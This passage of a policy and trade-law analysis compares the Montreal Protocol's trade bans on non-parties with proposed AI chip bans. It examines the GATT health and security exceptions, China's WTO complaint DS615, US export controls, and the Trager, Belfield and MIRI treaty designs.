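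In his February analysis of Article XX, Fletcher considered ozone loss serious enough to satisfy paragraph (b). Under the opening clause, he treated a government's CFC policy as one of the "conditions" to compare between countries. If Taiwan's policy fell short, GATT members could restrict trade with Taiwan as they did with other non-parties. He even argued that they would have to, since sparing Taiwan would discriminate against the others. But on the literal reading, the Protocol would not require such a ban, so each government would be acting unilaterally.

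Britain settled on the literal reading that month. Sue Hogwood, of the Foreign Office, acknowledged that Britain could tell Taiwan it expected compliance but would find this hard to enforce. She thought a two-thirds vote at a meeting of the parties could in theory settle the matter, but that few governments would want to risk China's withdrawal. Britain then lobbied Brussels to use the words "any State not party" in its next regulation, but Hogwood noted that a June 1993 draft still mixed the two terms.

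The final text adopted Britain's wording but did not achieve the result Britain wanted. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994) banned trade with any "State not Party", then extended the bans to any territory outside the Protocol. It also let the Commission exempt a compliant territory without a vote in which China could take part. This was close to what Fletcher had thought GATT would allow.

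The European Commission used a similar power under a later regulation to lift the bans for Taiwan, citing its full compliance (*Commission Decision of 6 March 2006*, 2006). Taiwan had been a WTO member since 2002. Unless an earlier exemption covered it, it could have brought the complaint Fletcher foresaw, but it did not.

### Would the health exception cover AI chips?

Under one proposal for an international AI organisation, countries would trade AI goods, and inputs such as chips, only with states certified as meeting common safety standards. According to the proposal, such restrictions fit both the general exceptions and the security exception. On the same account, they should pass the necessity test if they effectively reduce the risks from AI, because they would protect human life and follow internationally agreed standards.

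This argument is strongest on the opening clause. If any state that meets the standards can be certified, even without joining the organisation, the restriction depends on conduct, as in the revised shrimp ban. If certification requires membership or an alliance with the chip-producing countries, the restriction has the flaw that paragraph 8 was designed to avoid.

The necessity test is harder to pass than the proposal suggests, because a government would have to prove, among other things, that the ban is effective. Scientists could measure ozone loss and trace it to particular chemicals, but a chip's effect depends on how it is used. The same processor can analyse medical scans or help to train a dangerous model, so a ban on a whole country would stop much harmless computing. The excluded country could propose less restrictive alternatives, such as inspections or sales limited to approved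 data centres, and the government imposing the ban would need evidence that these would not work.

Paragraph (g) is unlikely to help, since a chip ban does not conserve a natural resource in any ordinary sense. The proposal also relies on the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which allows product rules that protect safety or national security, and favours international standards. That agreement could support a safety requirement for imported AI products, but refusing to sell one country the same chip that others can buy is not a rule about the product's characteristics.

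### What changes when the reason is security

Article XXI, the security exception, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph covers action taken under United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. The United States has long maintained that the exception is self-judging, meaning that no panel can review a government's decision to use it.

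In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. The government could define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be a plausible way of protecting them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) notes that the ruling still left governments substantial discretion.

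A security defence can also fail the plausibility test. In 2020, a panel applying the matching exception for intellectual property found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster and the security interests it had invoked against Qatar.

The United States lost two groups of cases in December 2022. Panels found that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium was not an emergency that could justify US tariffs on those metals. Another panel found that US tensions with Hong Kong were not an emergency that could justify requiring Hong Kong goods to carry a "China" label. That panel held that an emergency requires something close to a breakdown in relations.

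| | Health: Article XX(b) | Security: Article XXI(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether the ban is necessary? | The panel | The government, in good faith |
| What must the government show? | That the ban helps to protect life or health, and that no reasonable alternative restricts trade less | That one of the listed circumstances exists, and that the ban plausibly protects its security |
| May it favour some countries? | Only if the difference is justifiable | Yes, because there is no opening clause |

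Security is therefore a better argument for controls aimed at a military rival than for a treaty that bans chip sales to every non-member. A government might show that chips sold to a rival would supply its armed forces, though this would be harder to show for chips bound for civilian firms. It would struggle to claim an emergency in its relations with Brazil just because Brazil had declined to join an AI treaty. A binding UN Security Council decision could bring the treaty's ban under the security exception's paragraph on UN Charter obligations, but any permanent member could veto the decision.

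A government also cannot easily combine the two defences. If it says a ban protects human life everywhere but allows unrestricted sales to allies that meet no safety standard, a panel will have reason to doubt the health argument.

### China's complaint and the missing appeal body

China began its WTO case against American chip controls, DS615, with a request dated 12 December 2022 (WTO, *United States*, 2022). China alleges, among other things, unequal treatment under Article I and unlawful restrictions under Article XI. It argues that the security exception cannot justify the controls because they cover civilian goods and are meant to preserve America's technological lead. China revised its complaint in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025. In the last addition, it objected that the updated American rules presumed approval of licences for some other countries.

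The case has not gone beyond consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reported in April 2026 that it had not reached a panel, and Völkerrechtsblog wrote in June that no panel had yet applied GATT to AI chip controls. China could have asked for a panel 60 days after requesting consultations. The United States responded that the WTO was the wrong forum for national security policy, according to the National Law Review's *Chips Chatter*. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations in January 2023, citing its 26 per cent share of world semiconductor revenue, the US Trade Representative again reserved its position on national security.

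According to Jaffe, it is "a surprisingly close call" both whether the chip controls breach Articles I and XI and whether the security defence would succeed. The breach looks easier for China to establish, since Article XI expressly mentions export licences. But GATT and WTO adjudicators have never found that export controls break these rules. In 1949 GATT's members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export restrictions. South Korea brought a case in 2019 over Japanese controls on chipmaking materials, then withdrew it in 2023 before any ruling.

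A Chinese victory would have little legal force for now. A panel's report becomes binding when WTO members adopt it, but an appeal suspends adoption, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. All seven of its seats are vacant, according to the WTO's review of 2022. The United States has blocked the selection of new members 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The losing side can therefore appeal and leave the case undecided, as the United States did with the cases it lost in December 2022. Without an adopted report, China could not get WTO permission to retaliate.

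Such a ruling would still carry some weight in argument. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) reports that Hong Kong cited earlier panels at a WTO meeting in September 2024 to counter the American claim that security defences are self-judging. A ruling could also bind other chip-producing countries. The European Union, Japan and China belong to an arrangement in which arbitrators replace the Appellate Body in disputes among members, so a European or Japanese government that lost to China over a chip ban could not block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no sitting members.

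## Chip bans in AI treaty proposals and in current export controls

Three proposals for governing AI would withhold AI chips from countries that do not accept common safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries that meet minimum standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on chip-producing countries' existing export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Like Article 4, each proposal makes trade depend on joining or complying, but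 each cites other precedents.

| | Who loses access | To what | How a country gets in | Precedent named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries without a certificate | Markets for AI products, and possibly chips | Adopt and enforce the standards | Aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies |
| Belfield | Countries outside an international AI agency, or in breach of its safeguards | The most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Take part, track its chips and pass the agency's checks | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
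| Scher and colleagues | Non-parties | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and many ordinary chips | Become a party | NPT, Chemical Weapons Convention and export control groups |

### What each design asks of an outsider

Under the certification scheme, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. In one version, the country would license AI firms, large data centres and any model trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Certified countries would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export chips to uncertified countries.

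The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of keeping the certificate. Paragraph 8 of Article 4 is similar, since a non-party earns an exemption only if it also refuses to trade with other non-parties. Trager and colleagues argue that this would ease the usual free-riding problem, because enforcement would continue unless governments acted to stop it. They also warn that the scheme would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

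For chips, however, a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient. Governments already consider other factors when they decide who may buy chips, so a country could meet every safety standard and still get none. The import ban could be hard to enforce, because a product designed with the help of an uncertified AI model may carry no trace of it. The Montreal parties gave up on banning goods made with, but not containing, CFCs for much the same reason.

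Belfield would restrict a narrow range of goods. He puts the most advanced AI chips at less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. His plan has four phases:

1. Producers give each chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies.
2. A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
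3. New chips carry security features, such as a way to estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the international AI agency.

If an excluded country later complied, the members could reassess its case. They would not have to readmit it.

Article VI of the MIRI draft sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties and of denial for sales to non-parties. Even a party could buy chipmaking equipment only with the unanimous consent of an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Non-parties would also need special authorisation to buy ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, including the processors in modern phones and laptops.

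Under the draft, a party would have to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility, and accept continuous inspection there. It would also have to stop research that could lead to superintelligence. A state can know these obligations before it joins, but the draft has no article on accession. The presumption of denial allows exceptions, but the draft sets no criteria for granting one to a compliant non-party, whereas Article 4, paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol does.

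Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need such an exception or a similar one. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could adhere to the agreement without signing. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Montreal parties had no such arrangement ready in 1992.

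The notes on precedent for Article VI cite the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, existing US chip controls and CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc. They do not cite the Montreal Protocol. The choice of precedent matters because CoCom was used against a rival bloc, not to encourage countries to join a treaty. The NPT is closer to the Protocol's Article 4, since it offers members peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections.

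In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Josephine Schwab argues that the Paris climate agreement failed partly because countries could leave without consequences, whereas the Montreal Protocol included trade measures against non-signatories. She wants AI treaties to have similar mechanisms, such as conditions on market access or links to liability. She is concerned with countries that leave, while the drafters of Article 4 were mainly concerned with countries that had never joined. The article covers both cases, because a party that withdraws becomes a non-party. But her proposal does not mention chips, so it offers little guidance on whether a chip ban would work the same way.

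### American chip controls and the way out of them

Current chip controls do not depend on treaty membership. Less than a decade ago, the United States had almost no such controls on China, according to Steinfeld in *Chips, China and Choke Points*. In 2016 it added the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE to its Entity List, which names buyers that exporters need a licence to supply, because ZTE had re-exported goods to Iran in breach of US sanctions. ZTE settled and came off the list in 2017. The United States added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020. It said it listed SMIC to keep advanced chip technology from supporting China's military modernisation.

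In October 2022 the Biden administration extended export controls from named Chinese firms to China as a whole. The new rules amounted to an embargo on technology that Chinese firms could use to develop or make advanced chips and supercomputers. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over many goods made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to sell to a Chinese customer. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricts only the trade of countries that have agreed to it.

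The "diffusion rule" of January 2025 extended chip export licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips with few limits, countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none, and most others faced caps. A government in the middle tier could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. This was probably the closest the United States has come to offering countries chips in return for known obligations, although meeting them did not move a country into the top tier. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule.

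The most recent rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear they will be diverted elsewhere. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale.

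China cannot end its exclusion by adopting AI safety rules, because it is in the strictest group under the arms embargo and the controls are part of a wider contest between the United States and China. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities".

The five newly restricted countries are in a better position, because the concern about them is smuggling, which their governments can police at ports and data centres. Better policing might persuade American officials to relax the controls, but those officials would set the terms and could change them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, can add firms to the Entity List without public consultation and hears appeals against its own licence refusals. Steinfeld notes that courts also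 tend to defer to the government on national security. ZTE did negotiate its removal, but it did so by settling a specific offence.

Article 4 treated non-parties more predictably. The criteria for an exemption under paragraph 8 were public, and a meeting of the parties, not a single rival government, decided who qualified.

### Few suppliers, and outsiders who build their own industry

Unlike the Montreal ban on CFC trade, which became stronger as each new member joined, a chip ban by a small group of countries could put strong pressure on outsiders from the first day because so few firms supply the world. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that the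 chips need.

Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear technology. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. The crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement he proposes would need the active participation of only a few governments.

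This early leverage lasts only as long as outsiders cannot make the chips themselves. South Korea could probably have become self-sufficient in CFCs in the late 1980s, but it still needed foreign markets for its electronics. Banning only chip exports puts no such pressure on a country with its own chip industry. In a post answering objections about non-parties, MIRI therefore suggests that members also ban imports of AI services developed outside the agreement. This would protect members' firms from competitors that spend less on safety, much as Article 4 protected firms that had given up CFCs.

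Steinfeld argues that export controls give the Chinese government and Chinese firms more reason to invest in their own technology. Belfield agreed in 2024 but thought China was years if not decades from self-sufficiency. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that China had an emerging supply chain of its own, which produced some notable AI chips. According to MIRI, China is trying to replicate every step of chip production, but progress is slow because modern computing hardware is so complex. A chip ban would therefore hurt China but could not cut off its chip supply completely.

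MIRI proposes bringing China into the agreement. It argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. The argument is convincing on manufacturing, but the plan depends on China agreeing to join.

A small leak would also matter more than it did with CFCs. A smuggled tonne of CFCs did a tonne's worth of harm, but a modest cluster of chips could be enough to train a prohibited model. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, the time needed to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is:

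| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

Estimates of smuggling differ widely. In 2024, Belfield described diversion as relatively small, but a year later Scher and colleagues wrote that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is 100 times the 1,000 H100s that would reach the limit in 12 days, although buyers would have to connect the smuggled chips in clusters to use them this way.

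MIRI replies that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a non-party's stock would gradually lose its value. But better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. If a country lost half its chips every year while its algorithms improved at that rate, it could still do 1.5 times as much as the year before (3 × 0.5). The improvement would probably slow if the countries that do most of the research stopped, as the MIRI draft requires. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the members' advantage.

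### Rented chips, and a product that members want to keep

A country that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them over the internet. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on physical shipments. This problem did not arise under Article 4, because a refrigerator factory cannot use a CFC that stays in another country.

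The MIRI draft does not prohibit non-parties from renting chips located in member countries. Inspectors would monitor those chips, so a foreign customer could not lawfully use them for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues say that members could go further and bar non-parties from renting chips or using AI models remotely. Monitored rental would let non-parties benefit from AI without much added danger, but it would also weaken their reason to join, since they could get much of what membership offers without accepting inspections at home.

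Closing the rental route would also take more than one government. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that companies tend to evade national measures through gaps between jurisdictions. It recommends that the United States and its partners combine limits on computing power with checks on who can use advanced models through the cloud. A chip treaty would therefore need common rules for data centres as well as for exports.

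The Montreal parties were also phasing out the CFCs they refused to sell, so the ban lost them fewer sales as they moved to substitutes. Members of a chip treaty would keep making and using AI chips, and their suppliers would lose sales for as long as a large country stayed out. That would give the suppliers a lasting reason to lobby for exceptions, so members could face stronger and longer pressure to relax the ban than the Montreal parties did. Outsiders could also face stronger and longer pressure to join, because chips would remain valuable to them, whereas CFCs became less useful as the world abandoned them.

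Continued use also makes compliance much harder to check. Customs officers could enforce most of Article 4 at the border. Enforcing a chip treaty means distinguishing permitted from forbidden uses inside working data centres, so the MIRI draft relies on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Monitoring would be relatively expensive for small countries. MIRI proposes that founding members carry most of the early cost and that richer parties give poorer ones technical help and share their costs, much as the Multilateral Fund does. Poorer members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes.

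### When the main outsider is a rival

China has the best chance of undermining a chip ban by American allies, since it already has leading AI developers and its own chip industry. Belfield acknowledges that China could see his agreement as hostile. He replies that existing controls already deny it advanced chips, whereas his agreement would offer a way to regain access if others could verify its assurances. This is an improvement on the controls if the allies would honour the offer. China might reasonably doubt that, since the allies would control the chips and could judge its compliance inadequate.

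The MIRI plan makes China, which would otherwise be the largest non-party, a founding member with the same veto as the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, while if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They expect that nearly all other countries would join if both did.

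But a chip ban cannot do much to persuade China to join a treaty if the ban is only fully effective once China has joined. The United States and China would first have to agree for other reasons, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough to do so in mid-2025. The Montreal trade bans did not bring in India and China either, as both held out for financial help. Money is unlikely to win over a government that thinks AI will decide its military position.

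Under the MIRI draft, parties could also respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on a country's data centres if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. Article 4 threatened non-parties only with lost trade. A country might join the MIRI agreement to get chips, to avoid an attack or because it shared the fear of superintelligence, so no one could tell from its accession alone how much the chip ban had contributed.
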